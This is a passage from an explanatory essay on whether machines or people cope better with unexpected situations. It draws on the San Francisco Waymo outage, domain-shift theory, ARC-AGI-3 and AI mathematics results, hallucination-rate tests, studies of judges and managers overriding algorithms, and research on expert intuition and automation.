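On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited too long for a reply and added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the road with hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually suspended the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought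 them back to its depots in waves.

Dark signals were familiar to the cars, but so many at once were not, and no single car could see how many there were. Each car made a cautious choice, but they all ran the same software and made that choice on the same afternoon. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Waymo's staff can answer four requests a minute and normally get one. If a power cut raises that to six, the queue grows by two every minute. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes.

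Waymo explained that it had set up these checks early on, when caution mattered more than speed, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. In response, it gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should help in the next power cut, but perhaps not in a different emergency. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. Besides putting out traffic lights, an earthquake could block roads and cut the connection between the cars and the people who answer their requests.

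Cases like these cannot show how often machines fail, because a collection of failures leaves out the successes. Nobody knows how many odd echoes the radars at Thule and Mount Hebo correctly ignored, because nobody reports a false alarm that didn't happen. Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings also comes without a count of the cars that got stuck. To find out how common failure is, researchers need either a theory of how errors grow as cases change or tests that include the successes.

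### How far can errors grow?

The theory deals with distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it meets in use. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a formula for a system's error on new cases, with separate terms for two kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the inputs change. A bank whose system learned from city loans might open a branch in a seaside town, where most applicants run seasonal businesses. In posterior drift, the inputs look the same but the right answers change. In a recession, for example, applicants with the same income and savings as before may no longer be able to repay.

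Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much damage such shifts can do. Their example is a spam filter that learned from one group of users and now has to sort a new user's email. In words, the error on new cases is at most the error on old cases, plus a measure of how far the old and new cases differ, plus the combined error of the best single rule for both. In symbols:

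εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½d + λ

Here h is the rule the system learned, εₛ(h) is the share of old cases it gets wrong, and εₜ(h) is the share of new cases it gets wrong.

Two rules that the system could have learned may disagree more often on the new cases than on the old ones, or less often. The value of d is twice the largest gap between these two rates of disagreement across all such pairs of rules. It ignores differences between the old and new cases that could not affect any rule's answers, such as a change in the colour of the application form when no rule uses colour.

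λ is the error on old cases plus the error on new cases for h*, the single rule that makes this sum smallest.

The proof takes three steps. If h gets a new case wrong, then either h* gets it wrong too or the two rules disagree about it, so:

εₜ(h) ≤ εₜ(h*) + disagreement between h and h* on new cases

By the definition of d, the rules cannot disagree much more often on new cases than they do on old ones:

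disagreement on new cases ≤ disagreement on old cases + ½d

And whenever they disagree about an old case, one of them must be wrong:

disagreement on old cases ≤ εₛ(h) + εₛ(h*)

Putting these together gives the result, because εₛ(h*) and εₜ(h*) add up to λ.

In the bank's old records, the shop owners and the long-established traders were the same people. Suppose its program could learn only the ownership rule or the trading rule, and each gets 10% of the old cases wrong. Among 100 new applicants, 30 are long-established traders in rented premises. The two rules gave the same answer in every old case but give different answers for those 30, so ½d is 0.30.

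Suppose that 24 of the 30 would repay, and that both rules also make six mistakes among the other 70 applicants. The trading rule then makes 12 mistakes and the ownership rule 30. The trading rule is the best for both groups, so λ is 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22. If the program happened to learn the ownership rule, the limit on its error is:

0.10 + 0.30 + 0.22 = 0.62

The program's actual error is 0.30, so the limit of 0.62 is correct, but the bank would learn little from it. The limit would also be 0.62 if the program had learned the trading rule, which gets only 12% of the new cases wrong. The limit can also exceed 1, in which case it rules out nothing.

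The bank also can't calculate λ until it knows which new applicants repaid, and by then it no longer needs the formula. Ben-David and colleagues assume that some rule works well for both groups. If none does, they write, there is no hope of finding a good rule by training on the old cases alone. A recession could cause this problem. The application forms would look the same, so d would not change, but λ would rise because applicants who gave the same answers would now repay at a different rate than before.

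The theorem also concerns averages over many cases. To estimate d, the bank needs a sample of new applications, and the full formula adds a term for the uncertainty in that estimate, which shrinks as the sample grows. A radar that detects the moon for the first time has no sample of moonrises to compare with its earlier readings. And an error rate of 1% over 10,000 cases means a hundred mistakes, which could all be small or could include one that starts a war.

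### Games without instructions

Researchers can also measure how systems cope with unfamiliar tasks by creating new ones. This is difficult because language models learn from so much text that they may have already read a test's answers. Partly for this reason, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to private questions when it revised its main index in September. It also dropped a well-known set of science questions because the best models had nearly mastered it.

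The most direct test of how machines handle unfamiliar situations comes from ARC Prize, a foundation that runs competitions in AI reasoning. In March 2026, it released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of simple games with no instructions. A player has to experiment to learn what the controls do, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. The games require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is, and people can solve all of them.

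ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 on games the foundation keeps private. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning between moves. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The model had turned each game into a short list of logical rules, written in its own shorthand, and used them to plan its moves.

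An earlier model had shown a similar improvement. In July, OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it was surprised GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on these games, because the model had solved long-standing mathematical problems. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. When OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories, it completed all six levels. Much of its apparent inability to learn was forgetting. The scores therefore describe a model together with the software around it, and a hospital that runs the same model in different software could get much worse results.

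Smaller systems have improved quickly too. ARC Prize's older test, ARC-AGI-2, uses visual puzzles that require working out a pattern from a few examples. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the best entry in this year's competition solved 91.25% of the hidden puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The winning programs had to run without an internet connection, so they could not look up answers or consult a larger model. In the ARC-AGI-3 competition, the winner scored 72.56%.

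Frieder (2026) explains in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* how one highly ranked entry learned new games. Each agent tried a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. It then recorded the confirmed rules and rejected guesses in a file it could consult later. Nobody trained the model on the test games. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using a single graphics processor and nine hours of computing.

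These results show that machines can act sensibly in situations their makers did not foresee. Their makers did not know the rules of the hidden games, and the systems discovered them. But the games are easier than Petrov's shift in at least two ways. Mistakes in a game do little harm, so a player can press every button to see what happens, while nobody can launch a missile to find out whether an alarm was genuine. It is also clear from the start that the rules of the game are unfamiliar. At Thule, the designers thought they knew what an echo from that part of the sky meant, and nothing prompted the system to look for a new explanation.

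### New proofs of old conjectures

AI systems have also done things in mathematics that nobody had taught them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems such as dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Finding the best division is hard, so programs look for a good one instead. The conjecture implies that, for many such problems, guaranteeing even slightly better results than the standard method does would be as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing.

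The theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In messages that her husband published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she called the new proof badly written and full of irrelevant citations, but she also wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones researchers had been using. *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that three other computer scientists had heard rumours of the proof and rushed to publish a milestone of their own.

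In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The computer-checkable version is 17.4 million lines long, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that a quantity called the permanent has no efficient formula of a certain kind, although the similar-looking determinant does (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The two proofs gave different estimates of how large a formula would have to be.

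It is hard to argue after this that computers only rearrange what their makers put in. Moshkovitz, an expert on the problem, did not recognise the central idea of the proof. If the neo-intuitionist objection were that machines cannot produce anything new, these results would refute it.

But a mathematical problem stays the same while someone works on it. Riemann's question has had the same meaning since 1859, and a proof either answers it or doesn't. Few tasks have clearer standards, in Moor's sense. Many of the proofs come in a form that Lean, a program for checking proofs, can verify line by line, so the people running a model can discard failed attempts with little effort. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results. Of those results, 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Complete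 Lean certificates accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

We can't tell how often machines succeed from a list of 372 successes, just as we can't tell how often they fail from a list of false alarms. They succeeded in about 9% of the 4,000 attempts. That is extraordinary for problems people had failed to solve for decades, and the failed attempts did no harm. An early-warning system can't work like this because it has no checker to catch its mistakes before anyone acts on them.

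These systems also did not have to notice that they were working on the wrong question. The system at Thule had to decide whether incoming objects were part of an attack, but it needed to check whether they were incoming objects at all. Being able to solve hard problems does not guarantee being able to notice such a mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol had proved an old conjecture about networks but did poorly at simple games until it could remember its own reasoning. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about a more recent model. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), he writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted, and that most user feedback has been negative. This is a critic's impression rather than a measurement, but it comes from everyday use, where people state problems less precisely than mathematicians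 do.

### Do systems know when they are out of their depth?

An unfamiliar case would be less dangerous if the machine could recognise it and hold back. Artificial Analysis measures a simple form of this ability with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions on many subjects. A model can answer or decline. The firm looks at the questions that a model did not answer correctly and works out how often it guessed:

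guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly

The firm calls this the hallucination rate. The best models of 2026 differ widely on it. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its newer GPT-6.2 Sol.

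Readers need the number of correct answers as well as the rate, because a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. Artificial Analysis has published both figures for some models, so it is possible to estimate what happens in 100 questions. The 2025 figures come from the paper that introduced the test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The firm has since updated the questions, so comparisons between the two years are only approximate.

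| Model | Correct | Wrong | Did not guess | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 2026 | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 2026 | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 gave the same number of correct answers, but GPT-5 made about ten more mistakes per 100 questions because it guessed more often. Gemini 4 Carbon gives more correct answers than Argon but also makes more mistakes. So having more knowledge does not by itself make a model better at recognising when it lacks an answer. OpenAI's flagship GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to guess than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, although it scored higher overall on the firm's index.

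The Gemini results show that a model can have broad knowledge and still be cautious, so language models don't have to guess often. A bank or hospital could reasonably prefer a model that has slightly less knowledge but declines to answer more readily. However, the test covers only missing facts. A model that declines to guess a footballer's date of birth might still fail to detect that a patient's symptoms fit none of the diseases on its list, because there may be several wrong answers that look right instead of a gap where the answer should be.

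Engineers can also check for unfamiliar cases from outside the system. Ben-David and colleagues describe one method, which is to mix old and new cases together and train a second program to tell them apart. If it can do no better than chance, the two groups are alike in every way that this sort of program can detect. If it sorts them perfectly, they are completely different. The result converts into a measure of distance closely related to d:

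distance = 2 × (1 − share of old cases misfiled − share of new cases misfiled)

A hospital might compare last year's patients with this month's. If the program assigns half of each group to the wrong group, as it would by guessing, the distance is 2 × (1 − 0.5 − 0.5) = 0. If it gets 20% of each group wrong, the distance is 1.2, and if it makes no mistakes, the distance is 2. The hospital does not need to know the new patients' outcomes, so it can run the check before any harm becomes visible.

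The check responds to every difference, whether or not it matters. If the hospital replaces its thermometers with ones that record an extra decimal place, the program could separate the two groups perfectly, even though the patients haven't changed. The check could also miss a serious change. If a common infection becomes resistant to the usual drug, new patients may look just like the old ones until the treatment fails.

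The method also needs a batch of new cases, while Petrov had to judge a single alarm. Engineers can measure how far a single case is from the examples a system learned from, but they have to choose which features to compare. If they leave out the one that matters, a strange case will look ordinary. The neo-intuitionists have a point here, because a detector for unexpected situations is itself a program with a list of things to look for.

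Even a detector that worked perfectly would only signal a problem. In San Francisco, the software in the stranded cars had detected its own uncertainty and sent requests for help, but the cars blocked the road because too few people were free to answer.

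## Do people do better than machines when the situation is unexpected?

The cars stranded in San Francisco were waiting for instructions from people. Waymo had assumed that people would judge an odd junction better than its software, and the neo-intuitionist objection rests on the same assumption about odd situations in general. A machine's failure supports the objection only if a skilled person would have done better in the same situation.

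People also fail in unexpected situations. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, one of the US Navy's most advanced cruisers, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down. Kahneman and Klein call this a catastrophic failure of expert decision-making, and the navy started a research programme in response on how people decide under stress. Petrov's success in 1983 and the Vincennes crew's failure are single cases, so neither shows how well people usually do.

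### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 review found that formulas usually predicted better than clinicians, also gave the best-known example of when to ignore a formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows he has just broken his leg. The observer should expect him to stay home. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that the records used to build it contain few or none.

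The observer has seen the plaster cast and knows that people with broken legs tend to stay in. A language model has learned the second fact from its training text, so it would probably make the right prediction, but only if someone told it about the leg.

Some psychologists thought every case was a little like this one. Gordon Allport argued in the 1940s that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport was right that each person is unique, but a clinician who doesn't know which of the unique facts matter may still have no better guide than the group's record.

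People can also see exceptions where there are none. Imagine using a rule to decide 1,000 cases, of which 20 are real exceptions. The rule gets all 20 exceptions wrong and 80% of the other 980 cases right. A person who may override the rule spots 18 of the exceptions and decides them correctly, but also mistakes 98 ordinary cases for exceptions and gets only half of those right.

| | Rule alone | Rule with overrides |
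|---|---|---|
| Correct among the 20 exceptions | 0 | 18 |
| Correct among the 98 ordinary cases that the person overrides | 78 | 49 |
| Correct among the 882 other ordinary cases | 706 | 706 |
| Total correct out of 1,000 | 784 | 773 |

The person finds nearly every broken leg and still makes the results worse. Overriding gains 18 correct decisions and loses about 29, because each false exception lowers the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 50%:

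98 × (0.80 − 0.50) = 29.4

Finding the last two exceptions would not be enough to make up the loss. The person would do better to become harder to convince. The gains and losses balance when the number of false exceptions falls to 60, about 6% of the ordinary cases:

18 ÷ 0.30 = 60

The same figures show how sure the person should be before overriding. If p is the chance that a case is a real exception, an override gains p on average from the real exceptions and loses 0.30 × (1 − p) from the other cases, so it helps on balance only when p is above 0.30 ÷ 1.30, or 23%. This person's rate was below that, since only 16% of the cases they overrode were real exceptions.

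This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If missing an exception did twice as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the same overrides would be worth making, because 2 × 18 is more than 29. So people who watch for rare disasters can reasonably override more freely than people who approve loans.

### Bail judges who overrule an algorithm

In real life, nobody knows in advance which cases are true exceptions, but researchers can check whether overriding an algorithm improves results overall. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, did this for 62 bail judges in a large American city, using 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, releasing 54% of the defendants it recommended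 detaining and jailing 12% of those it recommended releasing.

The judges also had information that the algorithm did not use. In one case, the report they saw described the defendant as homeless and charged with endangering children. An officer had added that the defendant showed signs of mental illness and was already on release for similar charges. If judges were going to find a broken leg, it would probably be among details like these.

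A strict judge will see less misconduct among released defendants than a lenient one, even if both are equally good at predicting it. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, the researchers estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores.

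Some of those low-scoring defendants had been jailed, which raised the same selective-labels problem that Kleinberg and colleagues faced. The researchers also relied on the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see misconduct from 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it from 13%. Extending that trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 14% for the whole group.

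By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. Nearly 70% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random.

Misconduct among the defendants whom the judges released was 15.9%, but the researchers estimated that it would have been only 14.7% if the judges had released everybody. The judges released 83% of defendants. For both figures to be right, the misconduct rate among the jailed 17% would have had to be about 9%:

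0.83 × 15.9% + 0.17 × 8.8% ≈ 14.7%

The judges were apparently jailing people who were safer, on average, than the ones they released. The 9% figure is rough, because a one-point error in the 14.7% estimate would change it by about six points. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that most judges can tell which defendants are exceptions.

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, so this was not just luck. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on artificial intelligence and judges, treats the evidence about these better judges as suggestive because 62 is a small sample.

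### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues could not reliably identify the best judges individually, so they divided the 62 into a group that was very likely to do worse than the algorithm and a group with a better chance of beating it. The better group overrode the algorithm no less often than the others, and did not differ clearly from them in experience, gender, race or politics. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, and no other background predicted performance.

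Both groups used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. The researchers built a model of the judges' decisions from those inputs, much as Goldberg had done with clinicians, to find out what the rest of the judges' thinking added. The weaker judges did worse than their model, as Goldberg's clinicians had, but the better judges did better than theirs, so they must have been using helpful information that the model lacked.

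The weaker judges were especially reluctant to release defendants who had no telephone number or who lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They paid less attention to the officers' warnings about aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. In a survey about setting money bail, they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could pay.

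The weaker judges also reacted to shocking cases. After they heard the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a very serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed after such a case. The case revealed almost nothing about the next defendants, who had no connection with it, but it made ordinary defendants look dangerous to the weaker judges. This is one way a person can come to see too many exceptions.

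The study measures all overrides, most of which probably had nothing to do with surprises. A judge might be excellent at the strangest 2% of cases and still do worse than the machine overall because of overrides in ordinary cases. The judges also usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. They had little chance to notice anything in person that nobody had written down, so the study is not a strong test of what skilled people can notice face to face.

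### Hiring managers and other overriders

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied managers who could meet the applicants they were judging. Fifteen firms hiring for similar low-skilled service jobs had started giving applicants an online test that rated them green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Managers could still hire whomever they liked. The data covered 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after the firms introduced the test.

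The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better colour rating went unhired. They then checked how long the new workers stayed. Length of stay matters in these jobs because the typical worker left after about three months and the firms paid for several weeks of training.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with a 6–7% shorter stay, even among managers at the same location. If the exceptions had mostly reflected real insight, the managers who made more of them should have had better results than their colleagues.

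Some applicants whom managers passed over joined the firm later, which allowed a more direct comparison. Green applicants who had been passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red one did, and yellow applicants about 12% longer. Managers might have made exceptions to get more productive workers rather than ones who would stay longer, but the researchers found no sign that exceptions improved output per hour in the firms that recorded it.

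The records did not show who had turned down a job, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had refused would appear to have ignored the test. This was less likely in months with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, and the results were similar when the researchers looked only at those months. But the firms did not randomly allow some managers to make exceptions and forbid others, so other differences between the managers could still explain part of the result.

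The evidence from medicine is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which many doctors who departed from guidelines for a heart-rhythm disorder did no better than random. They also cite a study in which doctors and their close relatives, as patients, followed medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more.

Judges sometimes override a tool for reasons other than better prediction. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a risk tool in Virginia that would have led to longer sentences for young people if judges had followed it. Judges often departed from its recommendations, which prevented some of that harm. A defendant's youth is not an unexpected circumstance, so the judges were probably disagreeing with the tool about how youth should affect a sentence. In Kentucky, judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than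 for similar white ones, so a tool meant to reform bail widened the racial gap in pretrial release.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much less likely to override recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants barely changed.

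A person may also be right to override a tool that is too strict. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed early data from a randomised trial in which judges received a tool's advice in only some cases, and found signs that the recommendations were harsher than necessary. The study of the 62 judges could not have detected this because it compared the judges and the algorithm at the same release rate.

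### How fire commanders recognise a situation

Gary Klein studied people who seem much more like the experts neo-intuitionists have in mind. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), he and his colleagues interviewed 26 fire commanders with an average of 23 years' experience. Each described a difficult, unusual incident, usually from the past year. The researchers identified 156 points in these incidents at which the commander could have acted differently.

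The researchers had expected commanders to compare a couple of options before choosing one. They found evidence of such a comparison at fewer than 12% of the decision points. At more than 80%, the commander recognised the situation as typical of a familiar kind and knew what to do in such situations.

Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. Suppose a commander arrives at a block of flats and sees a family at a third-floor window. The scene reminds the commander of similar rescues, so the commander thinks of putting up a ladder. The commander imagines doing it and realises a parked van is in the way. If the crew can place the ladder further along, the commander changes the plan and gives the order. If not, the commander gives up on the ladder and considers the next idea that comes to mind. The commander never lists all the options and scores them.

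This is a good description of how a person can act quickly without following a written procedure. Klein's team picked the incidents because they were not routine, yet most of the decisions in them still matched a pattern the commander knew. An expert may handle a new situation well because most of it is familiar.

The interviews are weaker evidence that the decisions were good. They relied on memory, and the commanders rarely saw themselves as choosing between alternatives, so the researchers often had to infer what the alternatives had been. The interviewers did look for signs of deliberate comparison before considering any other explanation, so their questions were biased towards finding it. But no one compared the commanders' decisions with those of a machine, or of a beginner who got lucky.

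Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making* retells one incident that did involve a real surprise. A lieutenant led a crew into a house and had them spray water on flames in the living room. The water had no effect, even when they tried again from another position. The lieutenant noticed that the room was getting hotter and was oddly quiet, and ordered everyone out without knowing why. A minute after they had gathered outside, the floor collapsed.

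The lieutenant had noticed that this fire was not behaving as a living-room fire should, but he hadn't worked out why. Leaving was a safe response to almost any explanation. If all his choices had been equally dangerous, noticing the mismatch would have helped him much less.

### When to trust an intuition

Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable clues to what happens next, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those clues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They base these conditions on Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, since people can only recognise patterns that exist and that they have had a chance to learn. Chess masters, for example, are thought to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on the board.

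A situation can be regular without being certain. A good poker player still loses many hands, but cards follow stable odds, so practice improves the player's bets. Share prices lack this regularity, because if public information reliably predicted a rise, investors would already have pushed the price up.

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a feeling about which patients would soon develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and they did fall ill. But he did not wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

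A completely new situation doesn't meet the second condition, because nobody has had a chance to learn it. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports has been damaged. They would not have learned from years of fighting ordinary fires how long such a building will stand. They might still have a strong intuition about it, because people have intuitions whether or not they have the relevant skill. A mistaken intuition also feels the same as a sound one.

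The theory that best explains skilled intuition also predicts that it will fail when the situation is new, which seems to leave the neo-intuitionist with very little. However, Klein pointed out that recognising an anomaly is itself a sign of expertise. Some doctors know the usual patterns well enough to notice when a patient's symptoms fit no familiar disease, and they then stop to search deliberately for the cause. The lieutenant's retreat and Petrov's doubts about an attack with only five missiles fit this description.

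Kahneman was more struck by experts who don't notice the limits of their skill. He and Klein agreed that most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, and have trouble telling which are which. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products, and may wrongly feel just as able to judge whether its shares are cheap. But weather forecasters and engineers often refuse to give opinions outside their field. Kahneman and Klein suggest that people learn their limits in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes.

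So experience can help a person notice that something is wrong without helping them know what to do about it. This is a bigger problem for a pilot, who often has to act at once, than for a doctor, who can order another test.

### Simple rules in an uncertain world

In *Psychological AI*, the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer offers another defense of human judgment. He argues that complex algorithms work best in stable, well-defined situations with plenty of data, such as chess, but that simple rules of thumb, or heuristics, often do better when the future may not resemble the past. Because a simple rule ignores most details of past cases, less of it becomes outdated when conditions change.

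His best-known test concerns Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in 2008 to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. The system used the frequency of certain web searches, which engineers had chosen from about 50 million candidates because they matched past flu seasons. In 2009, swine flu arrived out of season and the system underestimated it. Google revised the system, which later overestimated flu for long periods.

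Gigerenzer and his colleagues compared Google's system with a rule that uses a single number. The rule predicts that the share of doctor visits for flu this week will be the same as in the most recent week with official figures. Over the years the system was running, the rule made smaller errors. It is wrong whenever flu is rising or falling, but new figures correct it, while Google's system could go on making the same mistake for months.

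This example is good evidence against assuming that more data and a bigger model always give better predictions, but weaker evidence against complex methods in general. David Lazer and colleagues, in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), found that combining Google's estimates with recent official figures gave better results than either alone. The searches did contain useful information, and much of the problem was that Google's method left out the latest figures. Forecasting bots built on far more complex models now do about as well as professional forecasters on questions about events that have not happened yet, which would be surprising if complexity were always a handicap under uncertainty.

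The flu rule is also an algorithm, and a pocket calculator could apply it, so it supports simple methods over complex ones, not people over machines. Simple algorithms can also reproduce some skilled judgments. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes a study by Dhami and Ayton (2001), who found that decision trees with only a few questions could accurately reproduce British bail decisions. In such a tree, each answer leads either to a decision or to another question. If a judge's intuition works like that, a computer can copy it, but matching the judge's decisions doesn't show that they were good.

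Heuristics can also fail in unexpected situations. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* notes that research in this tradition suggests people judge well on the kinds of problems they usually meet, presented in the usual way. A rule of thumb that suits one environment may not suit another. For example, someone who uses last week's flu figure to estimate this week's during a fast-growing epidemic will guess too low every week until it peaks.

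### Pilots and radiologists meet the unexpected

Experiments can test how experts respond to surprise without relying on their memories. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, gave airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator emergencies they had all practised, including a stall and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded promptly and correctly when an emergency came in the way they knew from training. When the same emergency came unexpectedly, their responses were slower and less appropriate, and varied much more from pilot to pilot.

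These pilots met Kahneman and Klein's conditions in one sense, since they had practised the emergencies many times with clear feedback. But they had known roughly what was coming each time, so they had partly learned to respond to the training session rather than to the signs of a stall. A machine that learns from too narrow a set of examples can fail in a similar way, like the lending program that learned about shop owners instead of long-established traders.

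In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look through lung scans for nodules, small lumps that can be a sign of cancer. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule in the last scan. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not notice it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked straight at it.

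Most of the radiologists missed the gorilla, although according to the neo-intuitionist objection, skilled people see what nobody told them to look for. The gorilla had no medical meaning, and the radiologists were doing what they had been asked to do. But concentrating on nodules had the same effect as the list of possible echoes at Thule, where the system was set up to expect missiles and the list left out the moon. A program for finding nodules would probably have missed the gorilla too, so the experiment doesn't show that machines do better either.

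Neither experiment included a machine for comparison. People and machines have both played the ARC-AGI-3 games, and GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median human tester. But the games don't test whether an expert or a machine would notice sooner that a familiar job has become unfamiliar.

People can get better at handling unexpected situations with the right practice. In a simulator study, *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) gave one group of pilots predictable exercises and another group exercises that varied without warning. The second group later handled an unexpected problem better than the first.

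## Does it help to let a person override the machine?

Autopilots do most of the routine flying, so pilots train for unexpected events. Many workplaces divide work the same way. The computer handles ordinary cases, in which it is accurate and never gets tired, and a person takes over when something surprising happens. This compromise appeals to both sides of the argument because it combines the machine's consistency with human judgment where it is needed.

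The bail judges and hiring managers who made results worse by overriding an algorithm at least dealt with cases every day. A person who steps in only when a machine fails gets far less practice.

### The ironies of automation

Factories and power stations had this problem decades ago. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation can make an operator's job harder. Engineers automate a process because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

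Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without use. When experienced operators change the output of an industrial process, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level. Beginners overcorrect, and the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner and be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. The process is also likely to be behaving abnormally when the operator takes over, so the job takes more skill than usual.

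The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

Watching the machine is difficult too. Even highly motivated people can't watch a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a company uses a computer because human judgment isn't good enough for the task, it is unclear how a person could judge which of the computer's decisions to accept.

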